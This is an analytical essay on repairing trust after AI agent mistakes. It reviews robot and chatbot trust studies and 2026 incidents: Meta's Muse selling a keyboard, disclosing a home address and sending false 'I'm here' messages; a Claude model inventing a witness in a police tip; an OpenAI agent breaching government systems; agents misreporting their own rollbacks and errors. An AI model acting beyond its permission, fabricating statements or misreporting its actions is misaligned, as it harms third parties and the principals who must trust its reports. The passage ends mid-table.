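Kox and colleagues had half their participants follow a robot and half follow a human soldier, and found no difference between the two groups in how trust fell or recovered. This is the most direct comparison among the recent studies, but it is weak evidence that people treat robots and humans alike. Each group had only 22 people, and the soldier was an on-screen character who couldn't hold a conversation. Participants rated him 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot.

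Webb and colleagues tested an explanation that a machine gave while refusing to help. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused one call for help, then came 30 seconds later. Half saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot first had to help someone leave the building. All the participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 throughout the game.

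| Message | Just before the refusal | Just after | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Explanation | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but by the end trust had almost fully returned among those who received it. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.026). A longer questionnaire completed before and after the game provides weaker evidence that the explanation helped. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and by 5.79 with it. The researchers found only the first decline significant, but the two are nearly the same size.

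The robot in this game also had an unusually good excuse. Learning about the evacuation corrected the players' false belief that it had done something wrong. The manager at the design firm has no such explanation for the deleted draft.

### When the machine reverses its own error

Tabatabaei and colleagues come closest to testing the undo directly. Fifty-four people each worked with a one-armed robot to solve six tangram puzzles, in which flat pieces fill an outline. In three of the puzzles, the robot froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it had.

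The researchers varied how the robot responded to its error. In one version, it simply continued. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised, and asked the participant to make any fixes. In the third, it named the error, apologised, and corrected it. The freeze was an exception because it left nothing to correct.

After the robot misplaced or failed to grip a piece, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged the failure than if it ignored it (p < 0.001). But trust was not reliably higher when the robot corrected its own error than when it apologised and left the correction to the participant (p = 0.15 for the failed grip and 0.49 for the misplaced piece). Most of the measurable benefit therefore came with the acknowledgement, although an experiment of this size could have missed a modest benefit from the correction. In their comments, some participants admired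 the robot for fixing its mistake, while others enjoyed being asked to help.

Earlier work found more value in self-correction. In an experiment by Lane and colleagues (2024), which Tabatabaei and colleagues summarise, robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. Lee and colleagues (2024) found in an online study that even an imperfect attempt at repair produced more trust than doing nothing. Moving a misplaced puzzle piece back without approval is easy to justify, because it can't erase a colleague's later work.

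These results don't show how an undo alone affects trust. A clean test would need four groups, one for each combination of whether the machine corrects the error and whether it acknowledges it. The tangram experiment had no group in which the robot silently corrected the piece, which is the case closest to an agent that restores a draft and tells nobody.

Acknowledging the freeze made no reliable difference to trust. The paper suggests that mentioning such a minor fault may even have done harm, since participants might otherwise have taken the pause for normal processing, but its comparisons don't establish that. The result fits the common practice of letting small mistakes pass without comment.

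The robot's failures also did less cumulative damage to trust than the phrase "three strikes" suggests. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure, but it did not reliably decline between the second and third. The failures were harmless, and the researchers had warned participants that the robot might make minor errors and would try to correct those it fully detected.

Chatbots can't take back what a user has read, but they can correct it. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot that used GPT-4o for its small talk. While discussing health, Drew made a false claim, for example, that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. Each participant later received a correction from Drew, from a second chatbot presented as an expert, or from a web page.

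| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (out of 7) | Drew's expertise (out of 7) | Fall in belief in the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections reduced the false belief about equally. Participants found Drew about 0.6 standard deviations more trustworthy when it corrected itself. They took the correction as a sign of honesty and an ability to learn, although both the mistake and the correction were scripted.

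Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their data can't quite show that, because they measured credibility only once, after the correction, and Drew might have scored higher before the mistake, say 6.5. It is safer to conclude that trust was higher when Drew issued the correction than when somebody else did. At the design firm, this would favour having the agent report its own deletion to the manager before a colleague does, though the manager would still have to answer for the deletion.

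### Whether people credit machines with integrity

If people thought of agents only as tools, they would see every failure as a failure of competence, and the more pessimistic findings about lies wouldn't apply. Some researchers consider "integrity" the wrong word for a machine because its intentions are debatable. They ask instead whether its purpose and the way it works suit the user.

There is some evidence that people blame machines less than humans for moral failures. Kox and colleagues cite a study in which participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence. They also cite Hidalgo and colleagues, who concluded from a series of experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their results. For example, in the trolley problem, where someone can divert a runaway trolley so that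 it kills fewer people, participants blamed humans for diverting it and robots for failing to.

On this evidence, an agent that misreads a filename might lose more trust than a human assistant who made the same mistake. It might lose less trust than a human would for ignoring a rule, provided that nothing bad came of it.

But people also react to a machine's broken promise much as they would to a person's. When Sebo and colleagues asked participants whether Echo had lied to them, the average agreement was 5.56 out of 7, and still 5.05 among those who had heard that Echo hit the wrong button and was sorry. Many participants who retaliated gave revenge as a reason. Twenty of the 82 felt they had made a promise to Echo in return, and 18 of those never froze it, even though it had broken its promise first.

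Some of Drew's users also felt deceived. One person who received the expert's correction decided the chatbot had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie". Drew's false claim was about health and involved no promise, so its friendliness seems to have made an ordinary error look like manipulation. This was one participant's comment, but it suggests a drawback of giving an agent a warm personality.

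People distinguish between failures of competence and failures of integrity in machines. In a laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that a robot's integrity violations damaged moral trust more, while its competence violations damaged trust in its performance more. After either kind of violation, a denial caused more discomfort than an apology or restitution. An experiment by Bai and Chen, summarised by Webb and colleagues, compared explanations for a robot's departure from an instruction. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it worst.

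None of this proves that people believe machines have principles. Someone can say a parking meter cheated them without thinking it meant to. Participants also know that a person programmed the robot, and some of their anger may be at that person. Kox and colleagues point out that a machine's choices ultimately reflect its developers' priorities, so people who resent a security robot for invading their privacy may distrust the companies that built and deployed it.

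When an office agent breaks a rule, many people will probably see it as disregard, but some may direct their distrust at the agent's principal instead of the agent. The experiments can't show how often this happens, because the researchers asked only about trust in the machine.

### Repair by update

A person who has made a careless mistake can promise to take more care, but nobody can remove the carelessness. With software, somebody can sometimes find and remove the fault. To trust the software again, the affected person then needs only good reason to believe that the fault is gone, and doesn't have to decide whether the machine is sorry.

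Some evidence suggests that demonstrated improvement restores trust better than words do. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which "model updates", changes that showed the system had improved, raised trust above its initial level. According to *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Hancock and colleagues' 2021 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that a robot's performance was the strongest predictor of trust in it.

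Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared good performance with several kinds of message as ways to restore trust. In an online task set in a hospital, participants chose 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine on its own or steer it themselves. On its own, the robot succeeded three times out of four. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. The long explanations described a remedy, such as a staff member cleaning a smudged camera lens.

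The researchers fitted a model in which trust is either high or low and can change after each delivery. They inferred the level of trust from the participants' choices.

| After the robot's delivery | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21% | 100% |
| Failure with a long explanation | 10% | 74% |
| Failure with an apology and a promise | 4% | 67% |
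| Failure with a short explanation | 0% | 83% |
| Failure with a denial | 0% | 88% |

The long explanation was the best message for restoring trust when it was low, but a single success was about twice as effective. Three successes in a row would restore high trust with a probability of about 51% (1 − 0.79³). These estimates come from only 16 people, so the difference between 4% and 10% may mean little. The long explanations also gave both a cause and a remedy, and participants could not check whether anyone had cleaned the lens.

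The model also shows that distrust can keep people from seeing an improvement. Participants with low trust sent the robot out only about half the time, and their trust did not recover when they made the delivery themselves. A colleague who moves all her drafts to a private drive after the deletion likewise won't see how well the repaired agent behaves.

However, trusting the robot more wasn't in the participants' interest. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, well below the 30 for steering it. The robot would have needed a success rate above about 87% to be the better choice. A message that restored trust without improving the robot would have lowered participants' scores, even if it spared them some effort.

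An update should restore trust only to the extent that it makes the agent reliable enough for the job. For that, someone must have found the cause of the error and removed it without introducing a similarly serious fault. Users also find it easier to believe in a repair when the failures seem to have one cause. In the tangram experiment, a robot that failed in two different ways seemed less intelligent than one that failed the same way twice, although trust in the two did not reliably differ.

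### Why users may be unable to verify a fix

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes something in 1% of its jobs, and the developer announces an update that would reduce this to 0.2%. A user thinks there is an even chance that the update works. If it does, the chance of 100 jobs without a wrong deletion is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 82%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. After 100 clean jobs, the user should be only about 69% confident in the update. Reaching 92% takes 300 clean jobs, or more than a year at five jobs a week. These figures are invented, but users would have the same difficulty confirming a fix for any rare fault.

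A developer can run 300 test jobs much sooner, though the user then has to trust the developer's report. Knowing what triggers the fault helps more. If the agent loses instructions in one long job out of five, as in the earlier example about Summer Yue's inbox, a faulty version has only a 4% chance of finishing 14 long jobs without losing any. The user could run those tests in an afternoon on copies of files that nobody needs.

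Some remedies are much easier to check than others. If the manager removes the agent's permission to delete files, the colleague can watch it try to delete a dummy file and fail. If the manager adds a written instruction not to delete anything, she can read the instruction but can't tell whether the agent will always follow it. A change to the underlying model is the hardest to assess because she can't inspect it. The agent's assurance that the problem is solved adds little, since Replit's agent was confidently wrong about its own rollback.

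An update also doesn't repair damage that is unrelated to the agent's future behaviour. The client may accept that the firm's agent will never again send out an internal note and still resent what the note said.

### The people these experiments leave out

Most of this research uses short tasks with unfamiliar machines. Participants talked to Drew for about 15 minutes, played the firefighting game for about 20 and worked on the tangrams for about 30. They had no history with the machine and no need to work with it afterward. The failures only lost them a few points or alarmed them briefly, because ethics committees don't allow researchers to destroy anyone's work. Trust might recover more easily in these conditions than after a real loss, but it might also recover less because people had little time to see the machine do well.

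Most of these studies measured trust mainly by questionnaire, and people's answers may not match their behavior. Among Echo's opponents, the group that retaliated most did not report reliably lower trust than the others. The studies of delivery robots and of Echo recorded what people chose to do, but those choices had no consequences after the session.

The largest gap in these experiments is that only the people working with the machine rated it, not others affected by its errors. The same was true of Yang and colleagues' TaskVM study, which came closer to office work. The colleague at the design firm didn't choose the agent and may never have spoken to it. She hasn't seen the hundred files it sorted correctly, so the deletion may be the only thing she knows about it. The self-correction that helped Drew might do little for her, because Drew had first spent time getting to know its users.

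An experiment modeled on her case would give one participant an agent and have it delete a second participant's work from a shared folder. The researchers would vary whether the agent restores the work and whether the agent, its user or nobody tells the owner. They would then ask the owner how much she trusts the agent and the user, and check a month later where she keeps her drafts.

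## Actions that look reversible and are not

When an agent deletes a colleague's draft, it changes a file, and the colleague is affected only once she looks for it. Other actions directly change relations between people. If an agent accepts a buyer's offer on its principal's behalf, the buyer can expect the goods. If it removes someone from a group, that person stops being a member. These social facts concern what people know about each other, what they owe each other, who stands accused, and who belongs.

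Sorting actions by the social fact they change gives different results from grading them on the R0 to R4 scale, which measures how fully someone can undo an effect. An agent can restore a guest it removed from a calendar event with one click, but the guest may take the removal as an insult. No study has compared the six kinds of action in the table, so the last column is a judgement based on research on belief and trust.

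| What the agent does | Technical inverse | What remains | Whose relationship suffers | Sense that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses information | Recall the message, revoke access | The reader's knowledge, and any copies | The person the information concerns and whoever was meant to protect it | Weak once anyone reads it; strong in some cases where the knowledge keeps doing harm |
| Accepts, promises or refuses in someone's name | Delete the message, cancel the order | An obligation, or an offer that has lapsed | The principal and the person who got the answer | Weak; seldom strong, because the other side can release the principal |
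| Accuses or reports someone | Withdraw the post or the report | Suspicion, and perhaps an inquiry | The accused and those who heard; the principal and whoever received the report | Weak once anyone reads it; strong for reputation among people no correction can reach |
| Enters a system without permission | Close the access, delete copied data | The owner's doubt about what the agent saw or changed | The owner and the agent's operator; the owner and the people whose data it holds | Weak; no good evidence for strong |
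| Overwrites or deletes shared work | Restore the earlier version | Lost time and new precautions | The principal and co-workers | Weak if anyone notices; seldom strong |
| Removes a person from a group, event or access list | Add the person back | Knowledge of the removal, and whatever the person missed | The person removed, the principal and the group | Weak if anyone notices; seldom strong |

### Why deleting a promise does not cancel it

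The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people do some things by saying them. Someone who says "I promise to come" in suitable circumstances makes a promise, and doesn't just describe one. Austin distinguished three acts within a single utterance. Suppose a seller writes, "You can have it for $10, come at nine." The locutionary act is producing a meaningful sentence. The illocutionary act is what the seller does in writing it, in this case accepting an offer. The perlocutionary act is its effect on the buyer, who drops his other plans and sets out.

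Deleting a message that contains a promise removes only the record of it. According to John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969), a speaker who promises sincerely commits to a future act of their own that the hearer wants and that wasn't obviously going to happen anyway. The speaker must intend to do it, and the words must count as taking on an obligation. None of these conditions requires the words to survive, and a spoken promise binds even if it leaves no record. For Searle, even an insincere promise creates the obligation, so a principal can't escape one just by saying that the software intended nothing.

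Normally a seller's obligation ends when he hands over the goods or the buyer releases him from it. Caponetto (2020), in *Undoing things with words*, distinguishes annulling a speech act, which means showing that it was void from the start, from retracting a valid one or amending its force. A buyer who finds that a message has vanished can't tell whether the seller means any of these. The seller has to say which one he means, and if the message was a promise, the buyer usually has to agree. Even then, the seller has asked for a favour, so their relationship is not quite the same as before.

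Refusals can be just as hard to take back. In *Hyde v Wrench*, an English case of 1840, Wrench offered to sell a farm for £1,000 and Hyde offered £950. When Wrench refused, Hyde tried to accept the original price. The court held that there was no contract, because Hyde's lower bid had ended the first offer. An agent that haggles automatically could end a good offer to its principal in the same way, and deleting the low bid would not revive the offer.

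A principal whose agent had no permission can object that no promise was made. Austin allowed for this objection with the example of a passer-by who smashes a bottle on a ship and names it. The ship has no new name, because the wrong person performed the ceremony. But the buyer can't see what permissions the agent had. Under the common-law doctrine of apparent authority, a representative's actions can bind a principal whose own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the representative had permission. Courts are still working out how such rules apply to software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, reports that California law now stops companies from avoiding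 civil liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

Even where the law would release the principal, he may still have a moral duty to the buyer. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who negligently leads another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent a serious loss from that expectation. On this view, a principal who discovers an unauthorised acceptance should at least warn the buyer before the buyer sets out.

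### A keyboard for ten dollars

In late September 2026, days after Meta released its personal agent Muse, the agent sold a keyboard for Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, and sent the buyer to his home while he was out. Robb had listed the keyboard on Facebook Marketplace for CA$15. According to the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, he gave Muse his address as the pickup location and told it to keep its messages "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always".

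Meta's AI agent Muse accepted $10 from a buyer named Usman and sent him the home address of the seller, Robb. Usman arrived at about 9:15 in the evening with his wife and daughter, and sent a photo of the door. At 9:27 Robb's account replied, "Yep, I'm here!", but nobody came down. Usman left at 9:38, and Robb got a negative rating. An hour later the account apologised, with the excuse that the seller "got tied up". Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's interviews with both men, reports that Robb knew nothing about the sale or the visit at the time. He first wrote to Usman himself 24 hours later.

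Whether Muse exceeded its permission is disputed. Robb says he expected it to ask before accepting an offer, and that he never allowed it to share his address with buyers. After talking to Meta, he said that "Allow Always" had let the agent answer every Marketplace message using the information he had provided. Muse told him it had wrongly treated the pickup location and the approval of automatic replies as permission to give out the address. An agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, as in the case of Summer Yue's inbox. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied publicly that in similar reports Muse had followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that neither his reply nor Robb's screenshots settled what had happened to Robb.

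Deleting the conversation would not have fixed any of the problems Muse caused, and speech-act theory helps explain why no single repair would have been enough. By accepting the offer, Muse gave Usman a claim to the keyboard, so Robb could honour the price or ask Usman to let him off. The address was a disclosure, and Robb could only hope that Usman would be discreet with it. Robb could correct the false statement "Yep, I'm here!", but the family would still have lost their evening. The apology also needed correcting because its excuse was invented.

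*An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Robb and Usman "eventually made amends". The damage between them was therefore not socially irreversible in the strong sense, though as strangers they had little relationship to restore. Making amends with Usman wouldn't by itself repair Robb's reputation with other buyers, who may see a bad rating without knowing what led to it.

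Robb told the agent to stop giving out his address and asked friends to test it, and he says it gave the address to five of them. If so, these disclosures are more serious than the first, because they broke an explicit instruction, while the first could be a misreading of a vague permission.

### When the other side does not know an agent is writing

Muse wrote in the first person from Robb's account, and nothing marked the messages as Muse's. Usman thought throughout that he was dealing with Robb, who didn't know he existed. As far as Usman knew, Robb had invited his family over, claimed to be upstairs and left them standing outside, so he had every reason to blame Robb. Such behavior looks like a failure of integrity, which the experiments suggest is the hardest kind to repair.

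If the messages had been labeled as written by software, Usman could have attributed the false statement to a software error. People who know they are dealing with software can also ask to speak to the owner before driving across town. Without a label, people blame the principal for the agent's mistakes as if they were deliberate.

A principal who tells the truth later answers the charge of lying but faces a new complaint. The other person spent time and courtesy on an agent they took for a human being, and the principal arranged it. Robb had a fair defence because he had assumed that Meta would mark the messages, and he complained that the agent was "almost imitating me". A principal who hid the agent on purpose would not have that defence.

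The truth also gives Usman reason to doubt everything else sent from the account. He had already received one false apology in Robb's name, and he might think a second written apology from the same account was false too, so Robb would do better to phone or meet him.

Research on AI-written messages suggests that being open about an agent also reduces trust. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues studied pairs of people who chatted using suggested replies. Using the suggestions made people seem more cooperative to their partners, but partners who suspected someone of using them rated that person worse. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found across 13 experiments that people who admitted using AI in their work lost some trust, and that those exposed by somebody else lost more.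 Neither paper tested an agent that makes deals alone. If the pattern holds for such agents, a principal who says nothing keeps a small advantage until the secret comes out, then loses more trust than they would have by disclosing the agent themselves.

### Disclosure to people and to the agent itself

An agent discloses information when it sends something out, but the principal also discloses information to the agent by connecting it to an account. Disconnecting the agent stops new access but doesn't remove what it has already copied. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that an agent with access to a credit card takes in its whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen.

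Early testers of Instinct, an invitation-only assistant, complained in August 2026 that they could not fully undo giving it access to their email. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) collects their reports. Claire Vo said she received a summary of her inbox hours after she had disconnected her Google account, and that the assistant told her it had stored her emails as plain text for later searches. Peter Yang said the assistant would not delete his Gmail records until the company responded to public complaints by adding a deletion tool. These are users' allegations. The company has said it takes the concerns seriously.

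A disclosure to software is in one respect easier to reverse than a disclosure to a person, because a company can delete stored emails completely, while Usman can't delete an address from his memory. But the user can't check that the company has deleted everything, so she has to trust the party whose conduct made her ask. Even a complete deletion may therefore leave her trust low.

The harm also depends on what the agent discloses. A seller would have given a buyer his address eventually, and most buyers forget it. But if an agent tells an employer about someone's illness, or tells a violent former partner where someone lives, that person stays exposed for years because the recipient still knows. These disclosures are the most plausible candidates for the strong sense, because the person may never again trust whoever let it happen. Moving house would make the old address useless but would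 not undo the rest of the harm.

### A witness who did not exist

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of misbehaviour.

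The model reached a page with a tip form and invented both a witness and a sighting. It wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description of a culprit.

The false tip seems to have done almost no direct harm. The tip system marked it as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them about it. If Anthropic had asked them the next morning to delete it, that would have undone the action almost completely.

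The message landed in spam by luck, and the police have not explained why. If investigators had taken the tip seriously, they might have spent days looking for the witness, and a family might have heard that there was a new lead. Withdrawing the tip would not have restored the investigators' time or the family's hope. The police made a related point in their statement, saying that unsolved cases involve "grieving families".

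A report to an authority reaches far fewer people than a public accusation, such as the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, but those people have the power to act on it and may have to. Once they open an inquiry, the sender can't end it by withdrawing the report. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports one user's allegation that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their Gmail account without permission. The article doesn't establish that this happened. If it did, the user could write again to withdraw the message, but the FBI would decide what to make of both emails, and a withdrawal can look suspicious.

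### Inside somebody else's system

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Bot Mutiny reports that the model had reached four government systems and that OpenAI's notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

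The prime minister's two judgements are consistent. A burglar who walks through a house and takes nothing has caused no loss, but the owner still changes the locks. The operator of an intruding agent can close the connection and delete whatever the agent copied, but the system's owner can't confirm this from outside and has to check its own records for changes. The owner may also have to explain itself to people who had no dealings with the agent. Patients trusted the government with their health data, and a breach gives them a reason to doubt the government as well as OpenAI.

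A developer sometimes has an innocent explanation for an intrusion. In July Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. This makes the intrusions look like failures of competence, but an owner whose system was breached can fairly ask why nobody checked the connection before telling capable models to break into systems.

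### The separate harm of late notice

The Philadelphia police complained that the model had submitted false information and that it took an "unacceptable" amount of time for anyone to tell them. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story republished by the radio station 102.5 The Bone, gives the dates. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police spoke of a two-month delay, but they learned of the false tip 81 days after the model sent it.

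One way to separate the harm of an act from the harm of late notice is to ask what the affected people would have objected to if they had been told the same day. In Philadelphia, the police would have deleted a spam message and perhaps complained about what the model had made up. In Australia, unauthorized access to a health data portal would have been serious even with same-day notice. Late notice therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the harm in Philadelphia than in Australia, although nobody has measured either.

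Late notice does its own harm because the affected person can't take precautions or look for consequences in the meantime. Evidence can also be lost while they don't know. If an organisation keeps its access logs for 90 days and hears of an intrusion on day 81, it has nine days to save the earliest records. After that, it can't check the intruder's account of the first day against its own logs.

The time a company takes to discover an error and the time it then takes to disclose it suggest different faults. A company that needs 72 days to find a false tip among its test records has weak monitoring. If it then waits to tell the police force that it holds false evidence, it may seem to care more about its own position than about the people affected. Nine days may be a reasonable time to establish the facts first, but the police don't know how the company spent them. Some legal deadlines cover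 only the time after discovery. The European Union's data protection law generally gives an organisation 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the regulator, counted from when the organisation becomes aware of it.

Long delays before discovery seem to be common. Vogel cites the security firm Manifold's public record of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to be discovered, and security controls detected only 11. The true median may be longer, because the record can't include incidents that nobody has found yet.

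The sender of a late notice can't undo the delay, only explain it and be quicker next time. But if people punish a late report as severely as a concealed one, a developer who finds an old mistake has less reason to admit it. The Philadelphia police knew of the tip only because Anthropic had reviewed its records and reported what it found. A developer that never looked would have escaped their anger. Anthropic could have given notice earlier by looking sooner, and the police could reasonably resent the delay while giving the company some credit for telling them.

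### Rewritten work and removed people

Deleting a colleague's shared work looks like an accident, but if a manager's agent rewrites her paragraph, she may read the new version as a criticism of her writing. The document's history may show the change under the manager's name. Restoring her text doesn't withdraw the criticism, so the manager has to tell her that nobody had judged the paragraph, if that is true.

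Removing someone from a group can hurt even when software did it. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) had people play an online ball-tossing game in which the other players stopped throwing to them. Participants reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower self-esteem, even when the researchers had told them that a computer controlled the other players. The game was short, and the experiment didn't test what happens when somebody lets the excluded person back in. But it suggests that explaining afterward that an agent removed the person may come too late to prevent the initial hurt.

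Suppose the design firm's agent tidies a project's access list and removes a designer who hasn't opened the project for a month. She tries to log in and can't. In many workplaces, people find out they have lost their job by losing access, so she may spend an hour worrying that she has been fired before anyone restores hers. The manager can probably repair this quickly, because she still has her job and the manager can explain why she was locked out.

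Suppose an agent finds a note in which a manager proposes taking an employee off a project, and it removes her access before the manager has decided. One click restores her access, but she will suspect, correctly, that the manager wants her off the project, and an honest explanation will confirm it. The damage is much harder to repair than if her suspicion were wrong, because the removal disclosed what the manager was thinking.

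Whether an agent can fully undo an action also depends on when it reverses it. If an agent removes someone from a Friday event on Monday and restores her on Tuesday, she has missed nothing. But if it removes her an hour before a vote and restores her afterwards, the group has already decided without her, even though her name is back on the list.

### Where the undo is enough

Many mistakes leave no social damage. If an agent writes a rude reply but leaves it in the drafts folder, it has insulted nobody, and the principal can delete it. If the agent changes a notification sound or screen colour, the principal can change it back. Gmail's "undo send" also avoids social damage because it holds an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds, and cancelling in that time stops the message from leaving. A recall, by contrast, tries to retrieve a message that has already arrived.

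In all these cases, nobody outside saw the action, nobody gained or lost a claim because of it, and nobody relied on it before the agent undid it. Some settings only seem private. If an agent makes a photo album public for an hour, other people can see it during that time, so making it private again is enough only if nobody looked.

Money can also settle some mistakes. Vogel contrasts a mistaken purchase, which the buyer may be able to return, with an intimate disclosure, which "cannot be taken back". Vogel also describes how the investor Jason Yeh asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table instead, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee. The fee compensates the restaurant, which probably thinks no worse of him, though he may trust the assistant less.

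An undo can therefore be enough for one relationship but not another. Katie Jacobs Stanton, another investor, said that Instinct had sent an email for her without asking. She called the email "innocuous", so there may have been nothing to put right with the recipient. The AI Downside reports that she disconnected her email anyway and wrote that "one unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero". It bothered her that the agent had acted without permission, even though the result was harmless. Her remark, like Jason Lemkin's vow never to trust Replit again, is poor evidence that trust can't return.

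### Whether distrust spreads

Someone who stops trusting one agent may also stop trusting the company that made it, or other agents. The news stories contain only hints of this. Sood mentions a person on X who deleted Muse after reading about Robb's experience, and also warns about assistants from other companies. But Sataua reports that downloads of Muse had "skyrocketed" by mid-October. This doesn't show that the incident did no harm, because downloads of a new product mostly measure curiosity.

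Experiments give better evidence that distrust can spread. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies, with 3,724 participants, on mistakes in public services. When participants learned that an AI system had failed, they expected another AI system to fail too. They generalised less from one human official to another. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than human beings. In *System-Wide Versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids* (Keller and Rice, 2010), people in a flight simulation had several automated aids, some less reliable than others, and treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated the unreliable ones. None of these studies involved agents that act in somebody's name.

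It is reasonable for some distrust to spread from one agent to others. Two agents that run on the same model may share a fault, and one developer's products may share a badly worded permission screen. Robb's experience is therefore good evidence about other people's copies of Muse and weaker evidence about another company's agent, although Vogel's examples suggest that acting without permission isn't limited to one product. Banks have begun to set rules for agents as a class. Vogel quotes JPMorgan Chase's chief executive as refusing to let in unvetted "outside agents", and reports that Schwab is blocking unauthorised ones. A bank might adopt these security policies without distrusting any particular agent.

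Whether people come to distrust the developer depends partly on whom the agent was acting for. In Philadelphia and Australia the agents belonged to the companies that had made them, so there was no separate user to blame. The Philadelphia police blamed Anthropic by name and also made a demand of "technology companies" in general. In Toronto, Usman first blamed Robb, and could blame Meta only after he learned that its software had written the messages. When an agent is not labelled, its user therefore takes the blame at first instead of its developer.

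Distrust that has spread to other companies' agents is harder to repair than distrust of a single agent. Meta can change its permission screen and show users the result, but that gives them no new evidence about a rival's agent. The rival has made no mistake to undo, explain or apologise for, so it can only show over time that its own agent asks before acting.

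## When an agent should ask first, and what it should say afterwards

An agent that asks before every action is unlikely to lose anyone's trust, but its principal would save little time by using it. An agent that never asks saves the most time until it does something an undo can't repair. One way to choose between asking and acting is to compare the expected cost of a mistake with the cost of the question. The agent should ask if:

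p × (T + S) > q

Here p is the chance that the action is a mistake, and T and q are the minutes of the principal's time that the technical repair and asking would take. S is the social damage, meaning damage to trust, reputation and relationships, measured in the minutes the principal would give up to avoid it.

Suppose an agent files documents and puts 2% of them in the wrong place. Each mistake takes ten minutes to repair, asking first takes one minute, and nobody else sees the mistakes. Acting without asking loses an average of 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 minutes per document, which is less than the minute a question takes, so the agent should act. Now suppose it is about to email one of those documents to a client, with the same 2% chance that it has picked the wrong one. The repair still takes ten minutes, but the manager would also give up 20 hours, or 1,200 minutes, to avoid the damage from sending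 the wrong document. The expected loss is now 0.02 × (10 + 1,200) = 24.2 minutes, so the agent should ask.

These figures are only illustrative, but a little social damage is enough to make asking first the better choice. With a 2% chance of error and a one-minute question, asking is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 50 minutes in total. The technical repair takes ten minutes, so the social damage has to be equivalent to more than 40 minutes of lost time.

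The rule as stated covers only the principal's own losses. A leaked note may hurt the client far more than the client's displeasure hurts the firm. A principal who cares about affected people for their own sake should include their losses in S, even if they would not complain.

### The same email to different people

The social harm depends mainly on who receives the email. In this table, the chance of error is always 2% and the repair time is always ten minutes.

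| Recipient | Social cost of a mistake | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
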